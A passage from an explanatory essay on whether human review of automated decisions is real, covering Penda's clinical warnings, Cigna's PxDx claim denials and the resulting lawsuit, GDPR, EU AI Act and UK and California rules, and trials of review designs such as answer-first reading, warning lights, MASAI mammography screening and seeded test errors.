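The panel was much harsher and found 716 of the 1,000 decisions unjustified. These were 214 of the 232 rejections, 487 of the 573 partial acceptances and 15 of the 195 full acceptances.

These verdicts very closely match the panel's opinion of the advice. Clinicians fully followed 180 appropriate warnings, and the panel approved 180 full acceptances. It approved only 18 rejections, although clinicians rejected 26 warnings that were neutral or worse, so it can have approved very few rejections of appropriate advice. It also disapproved of at least 446 of the 532 cases in which a clinician followed part of an appropriate warning. When the advice was good, the panel seems to have considered a decision justified only if the clinician did nearly everything the advice recommended.

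Expecting clinicians to follow every appropriate recommendation is too strict for a busy clinic. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, told Michigan Public that she finds the recommendations helpful about half the time and that the rest are seldom wrong. Her team may see five or six patients an hour, so appropriate advice is not always worth following.

Njeri also described a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. She thought he had a cold, but the software showed a yellow warning to check his heart because his pulse was fast. She heard a whoosh through her stethoscope, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect. If she had listened, heard nothing and not written it down, a panel reading the record might have concluded that she had ignored good advice. Records can also omit that a patient refused a test or couldn't afford a drug.

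The panel's view still deserves weight. Its members had 10 to 16 years of experience in Kenya, so they knew the clinicians' working conditions. Some warnings are about the record itself, such as missing vital signs, and a reader can judge those well. A clinician who has a good reason to depart from the advice should usually record it, because the next person to treat the patient may need it. The count of 716 is probably too high, but it would be surprising if clinicians had good, unrecorded reasons for most of the 206 outright rejections of appropriate advice.

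The reviewers may also have been influenced by the AI. They assessed both its advice and the clinician's response, and a physician who has judged the advice sound is likely to see a different plan as a mistake. Agweyu and colleagues could test this by giving other physicians the same records without the AI's advice and asking whether the clinician's plan was acceptable. Penda could also ask clinicians to choose a reason whenever they overrule a red warning, which would help distinguish warnings they considered and rejected from those they never read.

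The most direct solution is to have a second clinician examine the patient. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) did this at two outpatient clinics in Nigeria for *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery*. Health workers drafted a care plan for each patient and could revise it after feedback from a language model. They changed their prescribing for more than half of the patients. Physicians at the clinics examined and treated the same patients, and compared the original and revised plans without knowing which was which. The researchers also used laboratory tests for common conditions and had academic physicians review some of the notes afterwards. This design lets researchers check whether plans that look better on paper also look better to a physician who has met the patient.

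## Insurance claims and credit scores: when the law counts a human review as real

Penda's clinicians had the patient in front of them when a warning appeared, whereas a doctor who reviews claims for an insurer usually has only documents and may not have time to read them. In March 2023 the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at the US insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 requests for payment in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Many US states require a company doctor to review a claim before an insurer refuses it on medical grounds. Cigna's doctors had signed these refusals, and the dispute is over whether signing them counts as a review.

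### Cigna's PxDx system

PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis", is a matching tool, not a model that learns from data. Cigna keeps a list of tests and procedures, with the diagnoses for which it considers each one necessary. Software compares the codes on a bill with that list. Cigna pays if they match. Otherwise, the software sends the claim to a medical director, a doctor Cigna employs to review claims, who can approve the denial.

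Former Cigna doctors told ProPublica that they signed denials in batches without opening patients' files. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one said. Cigna sent its medical directors monthly scorecards of the PxDx cases they had cleared, and one director had rejected 121,000 claims in two months. At 1.2 seconds each, those rejections would take about 40 hours. Spending five minutes on each of the 300,000 denials would have taken 25,000 hours, or about 70 doctors working full time for the two months.

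Cigna calls PxDx "simple sorting technology" and denies that it involves algorithms or artificial intelligence. The company uses it for about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, and says 94% of the claims it checks are paid automatically. The check happens after treatment, so nobody goes without care because of it. Cigna's lawyers call the 1.2-second figure inaccurate in a court filing, the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025). They say medical directors look at the procedure, diagnosis code, coverage policy and other basic information submitted with the claim.

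The average can't show what the doctors did with any particular claim. A doctor who spent a minute on one claim in fifty and no time on the other 49 would also average 1.2 seconds per claim. But Cigna's description of the review doesn't mention the patient's medical record, so the dispute may be less about what the doctors looked at than about whether it was enough.

Diagnosis codes can describe a patient poorly, which weakens the argument that a doctor has nothing left to judge when a bill lists none of the diagnoses for which Cigna covers a test. Nick van Terheyden, a physician, had persistent bone pain, and a $350 blood test confirmed that he lacked vitamin D. Cigna refused to pay, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency. Seven months after the test, an independent reviewer read his record and found the test justified. The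 software may have applied Cigna's list of covered diagnoses perfectly. Any fault would then have been in the list, and a doctor who saw only the codes couldn't have noticed it. Reading the records wasn't enough either, since the second doctor cited them and still upheld the refusal.

Cigna's planning documents suggest that it didn't expect its doctors to disagree with the list often. In 2014, before adding a test for nerve damage to the list, it estimated that it would refuse more than 17,800 claims a year and save about $2.4 million. The forecast may have allowed for a few overrides, but it would have been hard for Cigna to make if doctors were going to judge each patient afresh.

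### What the court has ruled

Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. Their health plans promised that a medical director would decide whether treatment was medically necessary, and Cigna argued that it had kept the promise because doctors operated the system. Judge Dale Drozd of the US District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected that reading in his *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025). He held that the plan's plain language doesn't allow an algorithm to decide, even if a medical director "pushes the button".

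California law also allows only a licensed physician, or another licensed health professional competent in the clinical issues, to refuse treatment as medically unnecessary. Drozd accepted that the plaintiffs had described a breach of this rule, since they alleged that a doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on a request can't even oversee the algorithm. Cigna argued that federal employee benefits law overrides the rule, but Drozd disagreed because the rule regulates insurance.

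At that stage a judge must assume that the plaintiffs' allegations are true, so the order doesn't establish how long anybody spent on a claim. Drozd dismissed the claim for unpaid benefits because the plaintiffs hadn't identified plan terms that covered their treatment. He also dismissed three plaintiffs' complaints about PxDx because they didn't rebut Cigna's evidence that it hadn't used PxDx on their bills. The other plaintiffs could still sue over who had made the decision, so a right to a real review can support a lawsuit even when the right to payment is in doubt.

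Another plaintiff left the case in August 2026, leaving two named plaintiffs, according to the *Joint Stipulation* (2026). Hoff (2026), in *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*, reports that on October 30 the plaintiffs asked the court to let them sue on behalf of 3 million people. In the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), both sides proposed a timetable for exchanging arguments about that request until March 2027. The court has not yet decided whether the allegations are true.

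### When a credit score is the decision

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

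If someone takes a real part in a decision before it is made, the decision isn't solely automated and Article 22 doesn't apply. Otherwise, the person affected can usually ask for a human review afterwards. Organisations therefore have an incentive to give an employee a token role and claim that the rule doesn't apply.

European data protection regulators' *Guidelines on Automated Individual Decision-Making and Profiling* (2018) warn organisations against "fabricating human involvement". A review doesn't count if an employee routinely applies the computer's result without any real influence on it. Oversight must be more than a token gesture. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

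In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice went further in case C-634/21, about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A lender had refused somebody a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. When the applicant asked how the agency had calculated the score, it declined to give details, citing trade secrecy. SCHUFA argued that it had only produced a number and that the lender had made the decision.

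The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to make, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases. If only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, the applicant would have had no way to find out how the score was calculated, because the lender usually doesn't know and the agency could say that it had made no decision.

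This reasoning is persuasive because a score that determines the result is more than advice, even if an employee at the lender signs the letter. But the court set no threshold for "strongly", and a high rate of agreement with the score doesn't show how much the lender relied on it. A lender that refuses 98 of every 100 applicants with poor scores may be copying the score, or its staff may have examined each application and found that 98 were bad risks. Telling these apart requires evidence of what the staff did.

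### What the EU AI Act asks of reviewers

The EU's AI Act regulates "high-risk" systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. Article 14 requires their suppliers to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Its fourth paragraph has five clauses about what the overseers must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

| Clause | The overseer must be able to | Example for a loan officer |
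|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for faults | Knows that the score is unreliable for recent immigrants with short credit histories |
| (b) | Remain aware of automation bias | Knows that people tend to accept the score without checking |
| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | Knows whether "80" means an 80% chance of repayment or a rank among applicants |
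| (d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Can grant a loan despite a poor score |
| (e) | Intervene in the system or stop it safely | Can halt scoring when every applicant suddenly gets the same result |

Clause (b) is the weakest because it requires reviewers only to be aware of automation bias, not to resist it. Even the trained physicians in Qazi's trial did worse when the chatbot's advice contained planted errors. Clause (d) is more concrete, but a manager can still discourage a loan officer from using her override button.

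Article 26 deals with part of that problem by requiring the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. Neither article sets a minimum review time or requires the deployer to measure how many errors its reviewers catch, so a bank could appoint well-trained staff with full authority without knowing whether they notice any errors.

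These duties were to apply from August 2026. An amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them to December 2, 2027, for uses such as credit scoring, and to August 2, 2028, for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices.

The Act probably wouldn't cover a system like PxDx even then. Its definition of AI isn't meant to include software that only carries out rules written by people, and its entry on private health insurance concerns risk assessment and pricing, not claims. But Article 22 of the GDPR covers any solely automated decision with serious effects, however simple the software.

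### The UK and California

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK's version of Article 22. Under the new wording, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone assessing this must consider how far the decision relies on profiling. Ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful.

The UK has also relaxed the rule. EU law prohibits significant automated decisions, with some exceptions, while UK law now generally permits them if the organisation informs people and lets them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The UK keeps tighter limits for sensitive data, such as health records. A British lender therefore has less to lose by admitting that its decisions are automated. This is an advantage of the UK law because it weakens the incentive to employ people as token reviewers.

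The UK's regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, gave more practical tests in its *Guidance on AI and Data Protection* (2023), which predates the Act. Reviewers should weigh up and interpret the recommendation, consider other relevant factors, and have real influence over the result. Organisations should record how often reviewers accept or reject the system's output, and why. If reviewers routinely agree with the system and can't show that they genuinely assessed the cases, their decisions may count as solely automated. The second condition matters because reviewers ought to agree with a good system most of the time.

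California's SB 1120, which took effect in January 2025, is more specific about what a reviewer must read. When an insurer uses an "artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool" to review treatment, only a licensed physician or competent health professional may decide that the treatment isn't medically necessary. That reviewer must consider the treating provider's recommendation, the patient's clinical history where applicable, and the patient's individual circumstances. An insurer would struggle to meet this requirement with billing codes alone. The wording is broad enough that it hardly matters whether PxDx is an algorithm, but the law was not yet in force when Cigna issued its denials in 2022.

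California's rule also applies only when the insurer refuses or cuts back treatment, so software can approve claims without a doctor. This is a sensible use of doctors' time if wrongful refusals are the main concern. If Cigna's 94% figure is right, medical directors would need to read only about one PxDx claim in 17.

### Evidence of a real review

Most of these rules depend on some combination of five things: whether the reviewer had the information, time, competence and authority to change the result, and whether she used them. The time requirement is usually implicit and none of the rules sets a minimum, but a reviewer can't consider a medical history in a second. An investigator could look for evidence of each in an organisation's records, although any of these records can be misleading.

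| Test | Useful evidence | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Logs of which documents the reviewer opened | She may open a file without reading it |
| Time | The spread of review times, set against the difficulty of the cases | A case can sit open on the screen during lunch |
| Competence | Qualifications, training, and accuracy on cases with known answers | A licensed doctor may know little about the specialty |
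| Authority | Overrides that managers let stand, and targets that don't punish them | Managers can discourage overrides informally |
| Actual use | Overrides, and reasons that refer to facts of the case | Reviewers can paste in standard wording |

A reviewer's reasons are most informative when they include something the software didn't have, such as a symptom from a doctor's letter. Requiring reviewers to fill in a text box isn't enough to get such reasons. In the two Saudi hospitals mentioned earlier, most of the text that staff entered when overriding drug alerts was meaningless.

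Targets can remove a reviewer's authority without changing her job description. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, from the newsletter HEALTH CARE un-covered, describes internal documents from naviHealth, a UnitedHealth subsidiary whose software predicts how many days of rehabilitation a patient needs. For 2023, naviHealth set a target of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the software's projection, and staff who missed it risked discipline. For a 20-day stay, 1% is less than five hours. If the target applied to each patient, staff could hardly depart from the projection. If it applied to an average, they could depart from the projection only when longer stays for some patients offset shorter ones for others. Either way, a low override rate would be better evidence of the target's effect than of the software's accuracy.

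Even without such pressure, an override rate can have several explanations. Suppose three insurers each process 10,000 automated recommendations, and reviewers at each override 2% of them.

| | Wrong recommendations | Overrides | Errors caught | Correct advice overridden | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate system, perfect reviewers | 200 | 200 | 200 | 0 | 0 |
| Poor system, inattentive reviewers | 2,000 | 200 | 200 | 0 | 1,800 |
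| Accurate system, random overrides | 200 | 200 | 4 | 196 | 392 |

A regulator who saw only the 2% couldn't tell these insurers apart. In general,

override rate = AI error rate × catch rate + (1 − AI error rate) × wrongful override rate

The organisation can observe the override rate but doesn't know the other three numbers, and many combinations of them fit the same rate. Requiring a minimum override rate would make matters worse, because the third insurer meets a 2% quota by overriding at random and ends up with nearly twice as many errors as the software made. A high override rate is no better a sign of careful review, since hospital doctors override most alerts.

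Review times help narrow the possibilities. If the second insurer's staff took two seconds per case, an investigator could rule out careful reading. But slow reviewers may still miss errors. With a blind re-check of a random sample of cases, the investigator could estimate all three unknown numbers and so tell the three insurers apart.

### Can a duty to review make things worse?

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 policies that require people to oversee algorithms used by governments. Green argues that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them, as the research on automation bias suggests. He argues that the policies therefore legitimise flawed systems, because officials can point to the human reviewer instead of fixing the software or asking whether to use it at all. The policies also let agencies and suppliers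 blame errors on the employee who approved the result.

Green wrote about governments, but his argument fits the allegations against Cigna well. California required a health professional to make the decision. If the plaintiffs are right, the signatures of Cigna's doctors added almost no scrutiny but let the company present the output of a list as a medical judgement. A patient whose letter said that a computer had found no matching code might have been quicker to ask the treating doctor to correct the code.

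Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, point out that people in the process can serve purposes other than catching errors, such as giving reasons, treating the applicant with dignity, or being answerable for the result. The Cigna case supports this. The promise of a doctor's decision gave the plaintiffs a claim that survived when their claim for benefits failed. As a result, Cigna has had to hand over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents.

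Appeals also avoid a weakness of routine review, because the patient has already noticed that something is wrong and can supply information the software lacked. Van Terheyden got his money by appealing. But Cigna estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal a PxDx denial, or 15,000 of the 300,000. Even if every appeal succeeded, the other 285,000 denials would stand without further review.

The success rate of appeals doesn't show how many of the unappealed denials were wrong. HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that private Medicare plans, which cover mainly older Americans, denied 3.2 million requests for advance approval of treatment in 2023. Patients appealed about 12% of the denials and won more than 80% of those appeals. At an 80% success rate, anywhere from about 10% to 98% of all denials would have been reversed if every one had been appealed. The widely quoted "90% error rate" of naviHealth's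 software is even less informative about denials overall, because it comes from a lawsuit's allegation about reversed denials, and according to the same lawsuit only about 0.2% of patients appealed.

The right to contest a decision is therefore worth keeping, but it is a poor substitute for evidence that the original decisions are sound. Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm before adopting it, show by experiment that the proposed oversight works, and submit both to public approval. Public approval is harder to apply to a private insurer, but an insurer can still gather the evidence. In 2014 Cigna could have taken a few hundred past claims for the nerve test, asked independent doctors to read the full files, and counted how many justified tests the new list would refuse. It could then have given its medical directors the same claims under normal working conditions and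 counted how many of those refusals they stopped.

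## Ways of arranging human review that have been tested

Ben Green wants organisations to show by experiment that their oversight works, so they need an arrangement to test. Researchers have tried several, mostly in medicine. They have changed who answers first, added warnings about doubtful advice, used software to select which cases need two readers, and planted known errors to see how many reviewers catch.

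### Who answers first

A doctor who reads the software's diagnosis before forming her own may fix on it and stop looking for alternatives, which psychologists call anchoring. Having her answer first seems an obvious remedy. Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested this in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, with 70 US physicians and a version of GPT-4 instructed to act as a partner in diagnosis. Each physician had an hour for up to six written cases. One group saw the AI's diagnoses and its suggested next steps before answering. The other group answered first using ordinary resources, such as medical websites, then saw the AI's answer and could revise their own.

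Graders who didn't know where the answers came from gave an average score of 85% to the physicians who saw the AI first and 82% to those who answered first, a difference that could be due to chance. The group that saw the AI first did significantly better on the final diagnosis and next steps, by 8.9 points. Cases took ten or eleven minutes, and physicians who answered first took about a minute longer, which could also be due to chance.

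This result is weak evidence against making doctors answer first, because answering first is meant to help when the AI's advice is wrong, and the trial had too few such cases to test it. The researchers hadn't planted any errors, and the AI averaged 87% on its own. With advice that good, doctors who anchor on it will score well.

The answer-first group's initial answers averaged 75%, so seeing the AI's answer seems to have added about seven points. As in Goh's trial, some of that gain may have come from taking a second look. After the physicians consulted the AI, their scores for diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

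The doctors' answers also influenced the AI's. Physicians who answered first pasted their answers into the chat along with the case. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when the physician had gone first, and 3% of the time when the AI had gone first. Telling the model to ignore the physician's answer didn't reliably prevent this. A simple way to keep the second opinion independent is for the software to produce its answer before the doctor enters hers and hide it until she has finished.

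Experiments that included wrong advice have had mixed results on whether it helps reviewers to answer before seeing the advice. In the Milan mammography test, answering first gave radiologists almost no protection against a wrong category. Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, found a clear benefit among untrained students who searched mammograms for tumours. One image in ten had a tumour. The computer drew a red box around 60% of the tumours, put the box in the wrong place for 20% and drew none for the other 20%. Students missed fewer tumours when they searched the image before seeing any box than when the image and box appeared together, and they raised no more false alarms.

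Answering before seeing the computer's output may help more with searching than with judging. A red box draws attention away from the rest of the image, which does less harm if the student has already searched it. The Milan radiologists had to choose a category, and a wrong suggestion could still change their minds after they had answered. This explanation is speculative because one experiment used students and the other used six radiologists. Kunar also cites an eye-tracking study in which people searched less of an image when they expected the computer's marks to follow, so the first search may be less careful than it seems.

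Letting people decide whether to see the advice is a weaker arrangement. In another of Kunar's experiments, students who could ask for the computer's marks did so on only 34% of images.

### Warning lights and other friction

In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three designs that deliberately made an AI's suggestions less convenient to use, an approach they called cognitive forcing. Depending on the design, online participants had to decide before seeing the suggestion, wait for it to appear, or ask for it. They accepted fewer wrong suggestions than people who were given the suggestion with an explanation. But they gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most, so a supplier who chose between designs by approval ratio would probably drop the ones that protect users best.

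A 2026 trial by Qazi and colleagues, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a milder approach. Seventy-two physicians with AI training worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained clinically significant errors inserted deliberately. Half also saw a reminder of the model's accuracy on a standard test, along with a score and a coloured traffic light for each recommendation, based on the average rating from three AI models of different families.

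Physicians with the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (uncertainty range 1.4 to 13.9). If the whole gain came from the three flawed cases, it was about 15 points on each. That would be a substantial benefit for a cue that takes a second to read, though running three more models on every case costs money. We can't tell from the overall score whether the cues also made physicians reject good advice, or whether the reminder added anything to the effect of the traffic light.

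The traffic light may work less well on a model's own mistakes than on errors that researchers insert. Other models have a good chance of spotting an inserted error, but models trained on much the same text as ChatGPT may share its mistakes and show a green light.

Suppose doctors catch 50% of wrong recommendations when they review them without a warning light. If a red or green light is added to each recommendation, they catch 80% of the errors marked red but only 30% of those marked green, because green reassures them.

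| Errors marked red | Caught among red | Caught among green | Total caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 of 100 | 64 | 6 | 70 |
| 40 of 100 | 32 | 18 | 50 |
| 20 of 100 | 16 | 24 | 40 |

The light helps only if it marks more than 40% of the errors red, and below that doctors would do better without it. The threshold is (0.5 − 0.3) ÷ (0.8 − 0.3), so it rises if green makes doctors more complacent. A hospital can check its own lights by having experts judge a sample of green cases. Penda's researchers did this and found errors in a third of the treatments with a green tick.

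### One radiologist or two

In European breast screening, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The Swedish trial MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested whether AI could decide which mammograms need both. *Augmentation or erosion?* says the strongest evidence that AI assistance helps comes from breast screening and colonoscopy.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes an arrangement in which software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10, which were 7.2% of the total. The readers could see the score from the start. The software also marked suspicious spots on examinations scoring 8 or more, but the marks stayed hidden until the reader turned them on at the end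 of her own reading. Readers were told to recall women with the very highest scores for more tests, unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

The final results appeared in January 2026. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reported interval cancers, which are cancers that doctors diagnose between screenings or within two years of the last one. They include cancers that the screening missed.

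| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False alarms among them | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |

In a large randomised trial in a working screening service, radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with almost the same number of false alarms. Any financial saving is less certain because it depends on the price of the AI software, and the economic analysis was still under way as of the 2025 paper.

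The trial showed that the interval cancer rate was no more than 20% higher with AI than without it, which was its aim, but it did not show that AI lowers the rate. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), which reproduces text from The Lancet, overstates the result when it claims that AI reduces cancer diagnoses in the following years by 12%. The data are compatible with anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the difference as 0.21 fewer interval cancers per 1,000 women, with a range from 0.70 fewer to 0.28 more.

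Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Random assignment should have given the two groups of women similar numbers of cancers at the start. If it did, most of the other 65 would otherwise have been found at a later screening or never caused trouble. Finding them early may save lives, or it may lead to unnecessary treatment. Encouragingly, the trial found no increase in low-grade in situ cancers, which are the most likely to be harmless. The next round of screening should show whether the AI group has fewer advanced cancers.

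MASAI tested a whole workflow, not a radiologist's ability to catch the AI's errors. The two groups differed in the number of readers, the risk scores, the marks on the images and the instruction about the highest scores, so the trial can't show how much each contributed. The main results also don't include how often a radiologist working alone accepted a low score for a woman who had cancer. Some of those cases would be among the 82 interval cancers, along with tumours that weren't visible at screening. These gaps matter little to a hospital that needs to know which workflow finds more cancers with less work, but they mean that MASAI doesn't prove that radiologists resist automation bias.

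There is some evidence that the radiologists used their own judgment. Despite the instruction, they did not recall about 400 of the 655 women with the highest scores (they recalled 38.9%). Fourteen of the 16 radiologists had more than five years' experience reading screening mammograms, so a department with newer staff might get more false alarms.

*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reviews several other trials that divided the work differently. In one of them, ScreenTrustCAD, one radiologist with AI found about as many cancers as two radiologists, or slightly more (a ratio of 1.04, range 1.00 to 1.09). *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes another arrangement from the same trial, in which two radiologists read each examination without seeing the AI's result, and a high AI score sent it to a joint discussion even if neither had flagged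 it. This fully protects the first readings from anchoring, but it saves no readings and adds discussions.

### Errors that reviewers seldom meet

MASAI showed readers the risk scores partly so that they would suspect cancer more readily in high-risk examinations and less readily in low-risk ones, because people tend to miss things they rarely encounter.

In *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 mammograms with known cancers and 50 normal ones into the ordinary work of 14 radiologists at a Boston hospital over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. Six of them later read all 100 mammograms in a single session, knowing that it was a study, and missed an average of 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed during ordinary work, so those seven were visible.

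The laboratory session differed from the clinic in other ways, so rarity may not explain the whole gap. But Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, found the same pattern across 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people needed more evidence before they reported one, though their ability to tell targets from other things didn't consistently change. The shifts were larger in smaller studies, possibly because some studies with weak results were never published.

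Needing more evidence is often sensible. Suppose a faint shadow appears on 60% of mammograms with cancer and 5% of those without. If half of the women have cancer, a shadow means cancer 92% of the time. If only 5 in every 1,000 women have cancer, the shadow will appear in about 3 women with cancer and 50 without it, so it means cancer only 6% of the time. A radiologist who learns to ignore the shadow will avoid many false alarms but miss three of the five cancers.

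A person who checks AI output may catch a smaller share of its errors as the software improves. The total number of missed errors can still fall. For example, if errors fall from 100 to 10 per 1,000 cases and the catch rate falls from 88% to 70%, the number missed falls from 12 to 3. But a catch rate that the hospital measured on the old version would then be too high for the new one.

Telling people after every case whether they were right makes the problem worse, according to Caruso and colleagues. The feedback is nearly always that there was nothing to find, which reinforces people's expectation of finding nothing. A reviewer may therefore do better with occasional reports on the errors she missed than with confirmation of each correct approval, though very few studies have tested periodic feedback.

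### Planting known errors

Evans and colleagues' method can also measure how well a department reviews AI advice. The department plants seeded errors and counts how many its reviewers correct. If they correct 70 of 100, the catch rate is 70%, with a margin of error of

1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 100) = 0.09, or about 9 percentage points either way.

That is precise enough to tell a good department from a poor one, but not to detect a small improvement. The department would need about 290 seeded errors before the change and 290 after it to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the catch rate from 70% to 80%. Individuals are even harder to judge. Each of the Boston radiologists saw about eight of the test cases, and a catch rate of 70% based on eight errors could be off by more than 30 points. The department should also plant cases with correct recommendations, because a reviewer can catch every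 error by rejecting everything.

Airports have used a similar system for years. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system inserts a picture of a gun or bomb into the X-ray of a traveller's bag and, once the screener reports it, notifies her that the threat was fictitious. In the United States, screeners whose monthly score falls too low must take extra training.

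Becker's own experiments suggest that seeding can also make people more alert, within limits. Students searching for a rare letter T among Ls found more of the Ts in the ordinary trials when the researchers mixed in extra trials that always contained a T and showed them afterwards where it was. When students looked for both T and O, they improved mainly at finding the letter that the extra trials used more often. If a hospital plants only invented diagnoses in AI summaries, its doctors may therefore get better at spotting invented diagnoses but no better at noticing omissions.

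Seeding is more convincing as a way to measure the catch rate than as a way to raise it. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites an experiment in which bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped people find rare ones but also led to more false alarms.

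Test cases seeded among real ones need strong safeguards. Evans and colleagues gave their test cases fictitious names and identity numbers and blocked them from official reports. A radiologist who tried to file an abnormal report learned that the case was a test before she could call in a patient who didn't exist. The radiologists had agreed in advance to take part but didn't know which cases were tests.

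A hospital should never plant an error in the record of a patient who is waiting for care, because the error could remain if the software that removes it fails. It should instead use copies of old cases with new identities, keep them out of bills and disease statistics, and stop the test whenever the department is overloaded. Managers shouldn't use the scores to punish people, or staff will put their effort into recognising the tests.

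Seeding suits work that arrives as a queue of files, such as scans or insurance claims. It does not work for a program that drafts notes, because a doctor would notice at once that she had never met the patient in a planted note. The hospital has to check a random sample of those notes against the recordings instead.

### When a reviewer adds anything

A well-organised review may still do worse than the software alone. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. The losses were mostly in tasks that involved making a decision. Combinations tended to outperform both when the people were better than the AI, probably because they were better at judging when to overrule it.

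Those experiments predate the current generation of models, but later results fit the pattern fairly well. Everett's physicians scored 85% and 82% with GPT-4's help, while GPT-4 alone scored 87%, based on 30 answers. The differences from the AI's score were not statistically significant, so the physicians may have added nothing or made the results slightly worse. In an earlier trial with the same cases, physicians using an ordinary chatbot did significantly worse than the chatbot alone. Everett and colleagues credit their collaborative design for the improvement, but their physicians also had more experience with generative AI. In their trial, 8% had never used it, compared with 32% in the earlier one. Newer models probably score higher on such cases, which would make it even harder for a reviewer to improve on them.

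Written cases are also unfair to doctors, because somebody has already examined the patient and chosen which facts to include. At Penda, software flagged a baby's fast pulse, but only a clinician with a stethoscope could hear the murmur. A reviewer who has only the same documents as the software can catch its mistakes only when they don't make the same ones.

Radiologists have less to add in screening, but they still seem to add something. In ScreenTrustCAD, AI alone found 0.98 times as many cancers as two radiologists (range 0.93 to 1.04), slightly fewer than one radiologist with AI. Counting cancers also leaves out radiologists' work in rejecting false alarms. In MASAI, recalling everyone in the highest-risk group would have brought about 400 more women back for tests, most of whom probably didn't have cancer.

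### A worked arrangement for a radiology department

In an invented example, a radiology department reads 2,000 chest X-rays a month and uses software to classify each one as urgent or not urgent. The software is wrong on 100 of them. A radiologist working alone would be wrong on 80, including 10 on which the software makes the same mistake.

In one arrangement, the software stores its answer before the radiologist opens the image and shows it only after she has recorded her own. If either answer indicates an urgent problem, the treating doctor gets a provisional warning immediately, without waiting for a second reading.

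**Which cases get a second look.** The radiologist and the software disagree on 160 X-rays, 90 where only the software is wrong and 70 where only she is. A second radiologist reads all 160 without knowing who gave which answer. He reads them even if she changes her mind after seeing the software's result, because the Milan radiologists often abandoned correct answers at that point. If he is right on 90% of them, 16 errors remain. With the 10 X-rays that she and the software both got wrong, the total is 26 errors, or 1.3%, compared with 4% for the radiologist alone and 5% for the software.

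The result depends heavily on how often the two make the same mistake. If they shared 40 mistakes instead of 10, they would disagree on only 100 X-rays, and the final total would be 50 errors.

Nobody rates the 1,840 X-rays on which the radiologist and the software agree. When the second radiologist decides the software was wrong, he picks a reason, such as a missed finding or a false alarm, and the program attaches the image, the answers and the software version. This produces about 88 reports a month, 7 of them mistaken. The reports help engineers find faults, but the department doesn't use them to calculate the software's accuracy.

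Shared mistakes never cause a disagreement, so the department has another radiologist re-read a random sample of 50 agreed X-rays each month without seeing the earlier answers. Over a year, she would find about three errors in 600. That is enough to show that such errors are rare, probably between 0.1% and 1.5% of agreed X-rays, but not to detect a modest change in the rate.

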